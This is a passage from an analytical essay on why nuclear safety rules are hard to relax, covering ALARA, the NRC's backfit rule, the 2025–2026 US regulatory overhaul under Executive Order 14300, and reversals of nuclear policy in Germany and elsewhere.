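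The public blames a regulator for an accident, but hardly anyone blames it for a plant that nobody built. Works in Progress' *Taming the stars* (2023) makes this part of its case against current nuclear rules. Suppose that a rule costs the industry $100 million a year and prevents one accident in 10,000 years, and that the accident would cost $200 billion. An official who repeals the rule gets no reward, but would lose a career worth $5 million if that accident followed:

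| | Yearly gain from repeal | Loss if the accident happens | Yearly chance | Expected result of repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $100 million | $200 billion | 1 in 10,000 | +$80 million |
| Official | nothing | $5 million | 1 in 10,000 | −$500 |

The official loses only $500 a year on average, but has nothing to set against it and so keeps the rule.

The official's real risk may be much larger, because the public might blame the repeal for any accident, including one the rule would not have prevented. The United States has 94 reactors, according to The Regulatory Review's *Why U.S. Nuclear Licensing Moves So Slowly*. At the world's past rate of one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, they would have about a 1.4 per cent chance of an accident each year. If the official were blamed for any such accident, the expected loss would be $70,000.

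Either sum is tiny beside society's $80 million, so a politician who rewards the official or shares the blame can easily change the decision. Something like this seems to have happened with ALARA. In February 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon it along with the linear no-threshold model. The agency took six and a half years to refuse, and defended ALARA as a duty to take reasonable measures. President Trump ordered it to reconsider in May 2025, and by July 2026 it was proposing to drop ALARA. Little new evidence on the linear model had appeared in between, as Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*, point out. (The petitioners had also asked for far more, including a public dose limit 100 times higher.)

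Fear of blame explains the decisions of the NRC's career staff better than those of its commissioners, whom the president appoints. In November 2012 the staff recommended filters for the containment vents of General Electric reactors like those at Fukushima, to trap radioactive material when operators release gas to relieve pressure. The commissioners rejected the recommendation in March 2013, two years after the accident, according to the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear (2014). In August 2015 they voted three to one against asking for public comment on the idea, according to a critical statement by Senator Edward Markey in Three Mile Island Alert's *Markey* (2015).

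That month the commissioners also declined to require plans for handling a melted core, which remain voluntary, so inspectors cannot penalise a company for a poor plan (Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Rejects Recommendation to Require Nuclear Plant Owners to Establish Plans* (2015)). If the commissioners had cared only about avoiding blame, they would have approved both requirements.

### ALARA and its missing end point

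Jack Devanney, founder of the reactor company ThorCon, argues that under ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), any protection against radiation that nuclear power can afford becomes "reasonable". If a reactor could make electricity for 6 cents a kilowatt-hour and the market price is 10, the regulator can demand 4 cents' worth of further protection. If a fuel shortage pushes the price up to 12 cents, the regulator can demand another 2 cents' worth. When the price falls back to 10, the requirements stay, so nuclear power still costs 12 cents and is too expensive to build. Works in Progress makes the same argument, and adds that interruptions in construction stop builders from learning to do the job more cheaply.

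This would be a perfect ratchet, but it is not how the NRC's own cost test works. The agency puts a fixed price on each person-rem that a precaution averts, whatever electricity sells for. Take the valves in a reactor's cooling system. Many have seats made of an alloy that contains cobalt. Specks of it rub off, become intensely radioactive in the core and lodge in pipes near which people work, as Vernon explains in the blog post *A Nuclear Fission Regulatory Blank Slate* (2025). Suppose that replacing the valves would avert 400 person-rem over the life of the plant:

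| NRC value adopted | Per person-rem | In 2014 dollars | Worth of averting 400 person-rem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $1,000 | about $4,400 | $400,000 |
| 1995 | $2,000 | about $3,100 | $800,000 |
| 2022 | $5,200 (2014 dollars) | $5,200 | $2,080,000 |

If the new valves cost $1 million, they fail the test at the first two values and pass at the third.

The NRC chose the original $1,000 as an interim measure after hearings on routine releases from reactors. Studies in the record had suggested anything from $10 to $980, and the commission admitted that there was no consensus. It based the later values on what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of death, multiplied by the risk from one rem. The 1995 risk figure covered all the health effects that radiation causes by chance, while the 2022 figure covered only fatal cancer:

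1995: $3 million × 0.00073 = $2,190, rounded to $2,000

2022: $9 million × 0.00058 = $5,220, rounded to $5,200

The value has therefore risen fivefold since 1975, but only by about a fifth after inflation. The commission kept the interim figure unchanged for 20 years while inflation cut its real value by nearly two-thirds, a substantial relaxation that nobody voted for. The comparison is not exact, because the old $1,000 also covered damage to property outside the plant, while the 1995 figure covered only health (NRC).

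Devanney's argument describes companies' behaviour better than the NRC's formula does. The NRC now accepts that "reasonable" has gradually come to mean using any available means to reduce dose, partly because companies fear penalties. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gave McDermott the example of a worker who puts on full protective equipment and a respirator to enter an area with airborne radioactive material. The equipment slows the worker and can cause heat stress, which might do more harm than the small dose the equipment prevents.

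Other specialists think the problem is how people apply ALARA. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists points out that ALARA allows trade-offs against cost, and wants the NRC to improve it. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, had expected the agency only to clarify what "reasonable" meant. The NRC rejected this because it thought a clarification would not last. Yet its proposed replacement is partly a clarification. According to Kriha and colleagues, it would let companies ignore projected public doses below 25 millirem a year and, above that, use a cost comparison based on the same $5,200.

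Radiation specialists also doubt that ALARA costs enough to matter. The NRC expects its whole package of radiation changes to save the industry $9.53 million a year. Even if power reactors got all of the savings, instead of sharing them with hospitals and other users, each reactor would save about $100,000 a year, or roughly a thousandth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. Scientific American compares the total with the $30 billion or more that a new plant can cost. Emily Caffrey, the health physicist, told the magazine that the NRC's figures undercut the claim that radiation rules are holding back small reactors.

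The $9.53 million is only a partial answer to Devanney. It measures what companies would save by changing procedures now, and leaves out savings that the NRC could not quantify. It also reflects little of the cost of the thicker walls and extra equipment that designers may have added over 50 years of trying to reduce doses. But the bigger problem with the affordability argument is that reactor costs in the 1970s and 1980s went far beyond what utilities could afford, whereas a regulator that took whatever the industry could pay would have stopped sooner.

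### Owners who have already paid

Suppose a safety system costs $30 million to install and $200,000 a year to maintain. Repealing the requirement would save the owner of an existing plant only the maintenance. It would also save the owner of a new plant the $30 million, but that owner may not exist yet, and start-up companies have less influence than established utilities.

The ALARA proposal fits this pattern. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), existing companies may change their radiation programmes but do not have to. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects little change at today's large reactors. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, welcomed the proposal but said that operators would go on reducing doses. Work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive, so operators have their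 own reasons to keep doses low.

An accident at one plant can also bring inspections and shutdowns at all the others, whoever owns them. Vernon reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which operators fund to police themselves, often sets stricter standards than the NRC's. Exceeding the NRC's requirements can even be cheaper than just meeting them, because it keeps the NRC from getting involved.

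But owners have a strong interest in repealing rules that cost them money every year, such as those requiring guards and drug tests. The NRC's *List of Regulatory Actions That Rely Upon the Qualitative Consideration of Factors* puts the cost of a 2009 security rule at $590 million to $857 million, and that of a 2008 rule on drug testing and tired workers at $445 million to $694 million. If sunk costs protect rules from repeal, we would expect owners to lobby hardest against requirements for staff and procedures, while the builders of new reactors oppose requirements for concrete and steel.

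### Hearings, courts and emergency orders

An American agency usually has to repeal a rule the same way it adopts one, by publishing a proposal, inviting comments and explaining its decision. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in a car safety case that judges should examine a repeal as closely as a new rule. Opponents can therefore sue over a relaxation, and the agency has to explain why its earlier reasons no longer hold.

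Legal procedure probably made the relaxation that the NRC proposed in 2026 smaller than the president wanted. The president's order told the agency to consider fixed limits in place of the linear model, but the agency had examined and endorsed the model only five years before. The NRC kept the model, and Kriha and colleagues think this made its proposal "more legally durable".

The same procedure also obstructs tightening. In 2002, NRC staff began working to bring the agency's rules into line with newer, tighter international radiation advice. When the agency asked for comments in 2014, it received 90 individual replies and about 3,000 form letters, most of them against the change, and in 2016 it gave up after 14 years of work. But a determined government can evidently get through the procedure quickly. In 2026 the agency was issuing new rules and proposals so quickly that they were hard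 to follow, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026).

Staff shortages may matter as much as the law. The Regulatory Review describes an article in which David Adelman and three other law scholars blame slow nuclear licensing partly on understaffed agencies. An agency that struggles to review applications will also struggle to review its old rules, especially as nobody is waiting for that second review.

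The one real asymmetry between tightening and relaxing rules is that the NRC can order every plant to change at once after an accident, but has no equivalent power to relax a rule. It issued three such orders in March 2012, a year after Fukushima, without the usual analysis of costs and benefits. It can quickly exempt a plant from a rule, but the owner has to apply and justify the exemption, and the rule still applies to everyone else.

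### Treaties and directives

International commitments limit how far governments can relax their safety rules, but these limits are fairly weak outside Europe. Article 15 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires governments to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). The NRC argues that its replacement for ALARA, which requires more protection as doses approach the legal limit, still fits the IAEA's description of "optimisation" and therefore complies with the treaty. Other governments can criticise this reading but not overrule it, whereas the European Commission could take an EU member state to court for dropping ALARA.

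The treaty at least forced the NRC to argue that it was keeping the principle even though it was deleting the phrase. That makes it harder for the agency to claim later that reducing doses below the limits is pointless.

### Lost skills and invisible benefits

Relaxing safety rules may also disappoint people who supported the change. When a country stops building reactors, its experienced welders and specialist suppliers move to other work, and repealing a rule does not bring them back. The United States has connected only three new reactors to the grid since 2000. If the next one is late and expensive because the crew is inexperienced, voters will see that the rule is weaker but electricity is no cheaper.

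Regulators also have to relearn their work when rules change. The Energy Innovation Reform Project warned in July 2026 that reforms to the NRC could take years to show benefits while the agency and the companies adapted, and that some could slow licensing in the meantime. It therefore recommended narrow adjustments over sweeping change. Reactors would also remain complicated under any rules. Vernon estimates that a nuclear plant employs 20 times as many people as a gas plant of the same size, only partly because of the NRC.

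All this weakens the short-run case for repeal, but it doesn't show that the rules are right. A country that wants its builders to regain their skills will probably have to order several reactors as well as relax rules, and it may then be hard to tell which of the two brought costs down. The problem is much smaller for reactors that are already running. If the NRC drops a reporting requirement, plant staff save time the next month.

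### The backfit rule as a brake

Since 1985 the United States has had a "backfit rule" designed to slow the growth of requirements. In December of that year the GAO, Congress's auditor, wanted the NRC to stop imposing new regulatory positions taken by its staff on utilities unless a designated official had approved a documented analysis. The rule was meant to ensure this. A federal appeals court struck down the first version in 1987 because it did not make clear when the agency could consider cost. The NRC rewrote the rule, and the court upheld the new version in July 1989 (ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989)).

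The current rule requires a change to bring substantial extra safety at a justified cost, unless the change falls under one of two exceptions. The compliance exception covers changes needed to meet an owner's written commitments, its licence or the existing rules. Under the other exception, the NRC must require any change needed for adequate protection of the public, whatever it costs, and can consider cost only when choosing between ways of achieving that protection.

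The exceptions are wide because the NRC may also redefine what counts as adequate protection. It used the adequate-protection exception for two of its three orders of March 2012 and exempted the third from the rule. In 2013 it applied the cost test when it ordered owners to install vents that would work during a severe accident. The quantified costs exceeded the quantified benefits by at least $45 million, but staff also counted benefits they could not price, such as an extra layer of defence.

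NRC documents suggest that the backfit rule rarely stops a requirement openly. *Final Regulations and Order Directed to Nuclear Power Plants*, which covers 2011 to 2013, lists only three actions for which staff prepared a backfit analysis. The agency's list of decisions that relied on benefits without a dollar value has 15 entries where the numbers alone might not have justified the action. The commissioners refused only one, a letter about fire damage to electrical circuits, which staff had not classed as a backfit.

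These lists almost certainly understate the effect, because they leave out proposals that staff dropped after seeing that they would fail the cost-benefit test. In one large public example, a majority of commissioners in January 2019 removed big parts of a rule on extreme accidents that staff had sent them two years earlier. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2019) called the decision something of a surprise and thought it showed a renewed emphasis on backfit analysis. The backfit rule's effect seems to depend heavily on who the commissioners are.

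Whether a requirement passes also depends on cost estimates that may be badly wrong. The NRC thought a filtered vent would cost up to $15 million, while others said $30 million or more, according to Power Magazine. An error of that size could easily change the result. After the industry complained about the NRC's estimate, GAO published *NRC Needs to Improve Its Cost Estimates by Incorporating More Best Practices* (2014).

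Even a strict backfit rule would only slow the ratchet. It tests new requirements, so a requirement from 1975 that would fail the test today can stay in force indefinitely. It also gives little protection to reactors not yet designed. In 2009, the NRC could require new designs to have stronger buildings against aircraft impacts without requiring changes to existing reactors. Over time, such rules make new reactors more demanding to build than the ones they would replace. In 2026, the agency proposed a higher threshold for ordering design changes after construction has started, but this would help builders only once they have a permit.

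### Hard to relax, or worth keeping?

Most of these mechanisms exist in other industries. Officials who approve medicines also get more blame for harmful drugs than for delayed ones, and factory owners who have bought pollution equipment have little reason to campaign against the rules that require it. Nuclear power is unusual in combining a standing duty to reduce radiation doses with a risk model that assumes no dose is safe. It is also unusual in how long a country can go without building a plant, and in how much one company's accident can harm its rivals. These features make a ratchet more likely but not inevitable, as the commissioners' votes after Fukushima show.

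Resistance to repeal is poor evidence that a rule is bad. The requirement for emergency cooling in large reactors has lasted, and should, because the fuel would melt without it. Other rules are harder to judge because they were a mistake to adopt but are sensible to keep. Suppose that the $30 million safety system prevents $1 million of expected harm a year. At 7 per cent interest, installation alone costs the equivalent of $2.1 million a year, so the regulator should not have required it. Once the system is in place, however, keeping it costs the owner only $200,000 a year, which is less than the harm it prevents. The best policy is then to keep the system at existing plants and drop the requirement for new ones.

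## What happens when governments try to relax the rules?

Governments have found it easier to speed up licensing than to loosen safety requirements for reactors. The United States has been trying to do both since 2025 and has gone further than in any earlier attempt. But by early December 2026, almost every change in force affected only how a company gets a licence. The biggest cuts to safety requirements were still proposals, and regulators abroad showed little sign of copying them.

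### Below regulatory concern

In 1985 Congress told the NRC to find a way of exempting some very weakly radioactive waste from its rules. The agency issued a policy for waste in 1986, and in July 1990 a much broader one called "below regulatory concern", which also covered consumer products and recycled metal. It would have let the NRC stop regulating an activity that gave nobody more than 10 millirem (mrem) a year, or 1 mrem if the activity exposed a lot of people. The total dose also had to stay under 1,000 person-rem a year. Under the linear no-threshold model (LNT), the risks at those limits were roughly:

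10 mrem × 70 years = 0.7 rem, a lifetime risk of about 0.035%

1,000 person-rem × 0.0005 deaths per person-rem = 0.5 deaths a year

These risks are small, but the policy allowed power stations to send some of their waste to ordinary landfills. Audiences at the NRC's public meetings were furious, and several states passed laws to keep the waste under control. In 1991 the agency suspended the policy and tried to negotiate a compromise, but most environmental groups refused to take part. Congress revoked both policies in October 1992.

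Congress asked for the exemption, then stopped it after the public objected. Officials wanted the change, so their fear of blame cannot explain why it failed.

The same idea caused much less trouble in Europe. The Euratom directive of 1996 let governments release material from control if it would give people no more than about 1 mrem a year, and Germany applies such limits when disposing of rubble from old reactors. The main American limit was ten times as high, which may have made it harder to defend. But many American opponents objected to any radioactive waste in landfills, so a lower limit would probably not have satisfied them.

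NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, argues that the current American overhaul essentially revives the two policies. The comparison is partly fair, because in July 2026 the NRC proposed to let companies ignore projected public doses below 25 mrem a year, two and a half times the level that Congress rejected. But those companies would still need licences and the NRC would still inspect them, whereas the 1990 policy would have removed some material from NRC control.

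The next attempt came from outside the agency, in the three petitions of February 2015 against LNT and ALARA (the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable"). The NRC refused them in 2021. Some of the petitioners believed in hormesis, the theory that low doses of radiation are good for people, but the agency said it saw no compelling evidence for this. The refusal is weak evidence of a ratchet, because the petitioners wanted the NRC to abandon its risk model without an accepted replacement, and a regulator with no bias towards strictness might have refused too.

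### A law, an order and two missed deadlines

By 2024 the politics had changed, mainly because electricity demand was growing again. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act that summer by 393 votes to 13 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. The act required the NRC to license new reactors more efficiently and to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power, but it did not require the agency to accept more risk.

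President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, was much more ambitious. It called for a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's rules, with proposals due within nine months and final rules within 18, by 23 November 2026. Three weeks after signing the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner and former chairman.

The NRC missed both deadlines. In mid-March 2026, three weeks after the first deadline, the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* still listed future dates for most of the proposals. By 1 September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) showed final dates in 2027 for 15 of the order's rules, including new rules on security, very small reactors, environmental reviews and radiation. That month, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the work would continue "well into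 next year" (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, Reuters, 2026).

Even so, the agency moved quickly by its own standards. It wrote the new radiation proposal in about 14 months, whereas it had spent years on an earlier plan to revise its radiation rules before giving it up in 2016.

The main changes stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Change | Status | Does it reduce a safety requirement? |
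|---|---|---|
| Part 53, a new licensing route | In force since spring 2026 | In one respect: no aircraft-impact assessment |
| Use of government test data | Final rule, October 2026 | No |
| Faster hearings | Final rule, October 2026 | No |
| Narrower role for the safety advisory committee | Due in February 2027 unless objections stop it | No, but it means less outside checking |
| End of the aircraft-impact assessment on older routes | Due in April 2027 unless the NRC extends the requirement | Yes |
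| Removal of ALARA | Proposal; final rule expected in February 2027 | Yes |

Of the requirements in the table, the government has so far weakened only the aircraft assessment in the first row. That change is still theoretical because, as Gayed (2026) notes in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, nobody has yet applied for a licence under Part 53.

### Part 53

The NRC wrote its older licensing rules for reactors cooled by ordinary water. A company with a different design, such as a reactor cooled by molten salt, had to ask for exemptions from requirements that made no sense for that design. In 2019 Congress gave the agency until the end of 2027 to write rules that would fit any reactor technology.

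The NRC set out to simplify its rules with Part 53, but the first drafts were apparently another complicated rulebook, as people who believe in the ratchet would expect. Some of the companies that were supposed to benefit called the drafts too rigid, and others thought them unusable. But the NRC then changed the drafts in response to complaints and published the final version in March 2026, well ahead of the deadline.

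Under Part 53, an applicant must analyse the risks of its own design in detail but has more choice in how to control them. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that an NRC official expected reviews to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by half or more. In 2023 the agency estimated that the new route would save a single applicant and the NRC a combined $53.6 million to $68.2 million. That is about six or seven times what it expects the industry to save in a year from its whole package of radiation changes. The estimate is rough because it comes from an early draft, but it suggests that simpler licensing is worth more to a new company than looser dose rules.

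Part 53 is evidence that rules can become more flexible, but weaker evidence that they can become more lenient. A company using it still has to show that its reactor is safe, and may have to do more risk analysis than under the old rules.

### Around the November deadline

Three of the order's rules came out in the weeks before 23 November. The first, on data from government demonstration reactors, was issued on 22 October. The NRC had received 136 submissions on the proposal. The final version requires applicants to identify any difference between the demonstration reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety, such as a site with stronger earthquakes. On the day of the deadline, the agency issued non-binding guidance showing which of its requirements the demonstration data might help applicants meet, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs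 DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026).

On 30 October the NRC finished a rule on contested hearings, in which opponents challenge a licence application. These hearings often took years, but the agency now aims to complete most of them in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will start once the agency accepts an objection as worth hearing, rather than after its staff finish their technical review. This should save months, but it could also leave opponents arguing about a design before they have seen the staff's analysis.

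The third rule narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel of outside experts that warned in 1956 against building an unfamiliar reactor near Detroit. The committee would concentrate on important safety questions, especially "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. In Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change. The NRC published the rule on 17 November as a "direct final rule", which takes effect automatically, on 1 February 2027 according to Gayed, unless someone raises a significant objection. The NRC cannot abolish the committee, because Congress wrote it into law in 1957.

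All three rules could make licensing much faster without permitting less safe reactors. But reviewers with less time and less outside help might miss something. Nieh told Reuters that the agency would spend more than 18 months on an application if safety required it.

### Aircraft impact: withdrawn, then adopted

The NRC's 2009 rule on airliner crashes requires designers of new reactors to assess whether the core would stay cool and the containment would hold. The NRC treated the requirement as an extra safety measure and never said that adequate protection required it.

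In April 2025 a separate order, Executive Order 14270, required energy agencies to put expiry dates on their regulations. The NRC concluded that the vast majority of its rules were outside the order's scope, mostly because they were necessary for safety or were part of its licensing system. It did put expiry dates on some rules. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* lists most of them, including a hearing procedure last used in the 1970s and two others that nobody had ever used, and removing such rules will hardly affect any reactor.

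The aircraft rule was different because it had changed a real design, the AP1000. On 3 December 2025 the NRC used a direct final rule to add it to the list of rules with expiry dates. The agency received 15 submissions and judged that six of them, from three private citizens, two state agencies and an academic organisation, raised significant objections to this change. On 8 January 2026 it withdrew the expiry date for the aircraft rule and kept the others.

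Exactly three months later it adopted the expiry date again. Its reasoning is in NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026):

- Objectors said that ending the assessment would weaken safety. The NRC agreed that some designers would no longer have to consider a deliberate crash, but said the remaining rules gave adequate protection.
- Objectors said that another rule, on coping with fires and explosions, was no substitute, because it concerns what operators do after a crash and not how engineers design the building. The agency agreed that the two rules had "slightly different objectives".
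- One objector warned that owners could remove protections they had already built. The agency agreed that certain owners could change them, subject to its normal controls on modifications.
- The agency added that hardened cockpit doors and tighter airport security had made such an attack much less likely since 2009.

The objectors were more convincing on the second argument. A thick wall works even if nobody is there to fight the fire, which is why designers prefer it to an emergency plan. But the last point is a good reason to relax the rule, and regulators rarely relax a rule because a threat has declined.

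The requirement will expire on 8 April 2027 unless the NRC extends it. The NRC must first invite comments on the requirement's costs and benefits. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Moves to (Again) Sunset Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule* (2026) takes the episode as a sign that the NRC is willing to make significant reforms.

The expiry date matters more than this one rule. A requirement normally stays in force until someone removes it, so a cautious or overworked agency keeps it, whereas a requirement with an expiry date lapses unless someone renews it. In some circumstances the NRC will also have to put expiry dates of no more than five years on new regulations. Using them widely for safety requirements would directly counter the ratchet, but most of the NRC's rules remain exempt.

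### The attempt to drop ALARA

The Energy Department, which is responsible for the safety of reactors at its own laboratories, was the first to try to drop ALARA. It announced the change as a "significant reform" in an internal memo of 9 January 2026. But Campbell, Jochim and Noble (2026), in *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos*, cite a news report from 21 January that ALARA was still the department's standard. By July the department had stopped using it, according to McDermott. A company that tests a reactor with the department and then wants a commercial licence may therefore have to meet two standards, at least until the NRC finishes its own rule.

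The NRC's July 2026 proposal keeps the main dose limits but would end companies' general duty to keep reducing doses below those limits. Companies would instead take specific precautions when doses reached set levels.

Some of the proposed changes go further than Nieh's assurance that the limits "are not changing" suggests. The clearest example is the level for radioactive releases from a plant, which would rise from 10 mrem a year to 25. The NRC estimates that a person who received 10 mrem a year for 70 years would have a 0.04 per cent chance of dying of cancer as a result, compared with 0.09 per cent at 25 mrem. A company could also ask for a level of up to 100 mrem if it could show that reducing its releases was too expensive. Few people would ever receive such doses, because nobody lives at a plant's boundary fence all year, but the change would still relax the rules.

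Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University and a member of the ICRP, told Nuclear News that she could not see how to justify letting workers receive up to 10 rem in one year without considering their lifetime dose, for which the NRC sets no limit. She also worried that employers might reward workers for accepting higher doses. But she favours replacing the ALARA wording with a graded approach.

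Amir Bahadori of Kansas State University argued that even slightly higher doses would make it harder for a plant to refute claims that it is making its neighbours ill. Plants can easily do so now because existing limits on releases are so low. He also thought the expected savings could disappear if workers demanded more pay for higher doses.

The NRC's proposal on radiation protection has drawn criticism from several sides. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* accuses the agency of confirming the science behind LNT while abandoning the principle that follows from it. From the opposite side, the America First Policy Institute wants a formal review, with a deadline, to decide whether LNT is still the best model. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes new reactors, supports keeping LNT but has concerns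 about other parts of the proposal (McGuire).

The public had about six weeks to comment on the radiation proposal, compared with four months for the draft of Part 53. State radiation officials had warned the NRC in January 2026 that a change to ALARA or LNT would have effects well beyond the organisations the NRC licenses. The NRC replied that White House review of its rules had changed how and when it could consult people.

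### Are other countries following?

Within weeks of Trump's order, the heads of Europe's national radiation authorities reaffirmed their support for both LNT and ALARA and stressed that regulators should work "without undue influence" (HERCA, 2025). Their statement did not mention the United States, but the timing makes it fairly obvious that they were responding to the order. In July 2026, two weeks after the NRC published its proposal, ICRP chair Werner Rühm defended LNT to American radiation specialists as a practical way to make policy under uncertainty (ICRP, 2026). The IAEA's standards are also still based on keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable.

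Neither body has a formal say in American rules, and both have an interest in defending advice they have given for decades. Still, if the world's regulators mostly copied the United States, some would probably be reconsidering ALARA by now. It may be too early for that, since the American rule is not final.

Britain comes closest to following the United States, although its prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a taskforce on nuclear regulation in February 2025, three months before Trump's order. The taskforce's report, by the economist John Fingleton, appeared that November with 47 recommendations. Fingleton wanted a single commission to lead the many bodies that now regulate nuclear projects, and clearer guidance on when a safety improvement costs too much to be worthwhile. Within days the government accepted the recommendations in principle and said it would carry them out within two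 years, passing new laws where necessary.

The British approach would keep the principle that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable" but change how officials and companies apply it. The NRC rejected this option for ALARA, arguing that a clarification would not last. If both governments go ahead, it will be useful to compare the results. Hinkley Point C suggests that changing how the principle is applied in Britain will be difficult, because EDF never used its existing right to challenge a requirement there as disproportionate.

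### Reversing a ban

Several governments have reversed, or tried to reverse, a decision to give up nuclear power altogether:

| Place | Original decision | Attempt to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | A 2003 law to close all reactors by 2025 | Parliament repealed the law in May 2025, by 102 votes to 8 |
| Italy | Closed its last reactors by 1990 after a referendum; voters rejected a return in 2011 | The cabinet approved a bill in 2025 to allow new reactors |
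| Switzerland | Voters approved a ban on new plants in 2017 | The government proposed lifting the ban in August 2025 |
| Taiwan | A policy of closing every reactor by 2025 | Parliament allowed longer licences in May 2025, days before the last reactor closed |

These cases show that voters and parliaments can change their minds about nuclear power, even after a referendum seemed to settle the matter. They reveal little about safety rules, because none of these governments proposed to accept weaker containment or higher radiation doses to bring reactors back.

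Even a successful reversal may come too late. Belgium had already closed three of its seven reactors when parliament repealed the phase-out, and two more shut later that year because their owner had no plans to keep them running. In Taiwan, about three-quarters of voters in an August 2025 referendum supported restarting the Maanshan plant, but turnout was too low for the result to count. The plant's owner later applied for permission to restart it.

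### Germany's three-month moratorium

Germany relaxed its nuclear policy months before it abandoned nuclear power. In autumn 2010 Angela Merkel's government persuaded parliament to let reactors run for an average of 12 years longer than an earlier phase-out plan allowed. The Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011. Three days later Merkel suspended the extension for three months, and the authorities shut the seven oldest reactors while experts reviewed the safety of all 17. An eighth reactor was already out of service.

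In May 2011 the Reactor Safety Commission, which advises the German government, concluded that German plants were better protected than Fukushima Daiichi against floods and loss of power, but that some older ones were vulnerable to an aircraft crash. A separate ethics commission recommended giving up nuclear power within ten years. On 30 June, 111 days after the accident began, parliament voted 513 to 79 to do so. The eight reactors already shut down never restarted, and the last three in the country closed on 15 April 2023.

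The courts gave the owners little help. In 2013 a court in the state of Hesse ruled that the order closing the Biblis plant during the moratorium had been unlawful, partly because officials had not given the owner a proper hearing. By then a new law had ended the plant's right to operate, so the ruling could bring only compensation. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion for their losses from the exit.

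Many Germans had opposed nuclear power since the 1970s, and a previous government had already agreed to phase it out. The 2010 extension was an unpopular departure from that policy, so Germany's exit was not simply a panic. Still, Germany took less than four months to decide to abandon nuclear power, while the NRC expects to take 21 months to go from a presidential order to a final rule on ALARA.

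The exit has also become nearly impossible to reverse, more for practical reasons than legal ones. Friedrich Merz, chancellor since May 2025, has called it a mistake, and parliament could repeal the law quickly. But workers have been dismantling the reactors, and many of the people who ran them have retired or taken other jobs. Repeal alone would not bring the reactors back, even though burning coal and gas in their place has probably killed thousands of people.

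### Will the American changes last?

Supporters of the overhaul can point to reasons it might last. Congress backed faster licensing with large majorities from both parties, and ordered Part 53 in a law that Trump signed in his first term. A later president could revoke the executive orders in a day, but the relaxed rules made under them would stay in force until the NRC replaced them through the same procedure that makes strict rules hard to repeal.

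The backfit rule may protect it too. Suppose a company builds a reactor after the aircraft requirement expires, and a later commission wants thicker walls. The walls would have to pass the rule's cost test, or the commission would have to declare them necessary for adequate protection. The NRC has said in two rules that the aircraft assessment is not necessary for adequate protection, so a later commission would need a good explanation for changing its mind.

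The timing also helps the new rules last. A federal law lets a new Congress quickly cancel rules that agencies finished in the last months of the old one, if the president agrees. Rules that the NRC finishes in early 2027 will be too old for the Congress elected in 2028 to cancel this way.

Opponents have good reasons to expect at least part of the overhaul to fail. The NRC endorsed ALARA in 2021 and proposed to drop it five years later, without much new evidence and for a modest saving. A court might accept the agency's explanation that companies had applied the principle inconsistently, but it might also ask why the agency did not clarify the principle instead. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. George Joslin and three co-authors, whose article Nuclear News summarises, argue that regulators must now explicitly justify how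 they deal with scientific uncertainty. That requirement could make the new rule harder for the NRC to defend, but it would be an equal obstacle for a later commission that tried to bring ALARA back.

Another weakness is that the public may trust the agency less. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said in September 2026 that Trump's orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC, partly by requiring it to submit its rules to the White House. Nieh rejected this, telling Murphy that the agency still made its own decisions and took responsibility for them. He may be right about individual licences, but Hanson's dismissal showed commissioners that they could be dismissed too. If a president can replace commissioners who resist relaxing the rules, a later president can use the same power to tighten them again.

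An accident would be the hardest test, and it need not happen in the United States, as Germany's reaction to Fukushima showed. If the past rate of one core-melting accident per 6,700 reactor-years continued, the world's 440 or so reactors would have nearly an even chance of at least one more within ten years:

440 × 10 ÷ 6,700 = 0.66 expected accidents

1 − e^−0.66 = 48%

The true chance is probably lower, because operators run their plants much better than they did in the 1980s. But a 20 per cent chance would still seriously threaten the new rules. Congress would probably keep the shorter hearings and Part 53 after an accident, since it asked for faster licensing itself. The removal of ALARA would be much more vulnerable, because Congress has held no comparable vote in support of it. Few companies would have a strong reason to defend it either, since it saves the industry little and most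 operators say they will go on reducing doses anyway.

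## Should countries be allowed to regulate differently?

Countries should probably share minimum rules on containment, cooling and a few other essentials, and be free to differ on most of the rest. A meltdown would harm neighbouring countries, but one country's lax rules on paperwork or workers' doses would hardly affect them. The drawback is that every national difference makes a reactor more expensive to export. Even regulators that work closely together refuse to let a foreign approval replace their own.

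### What can countries learn from their differences?

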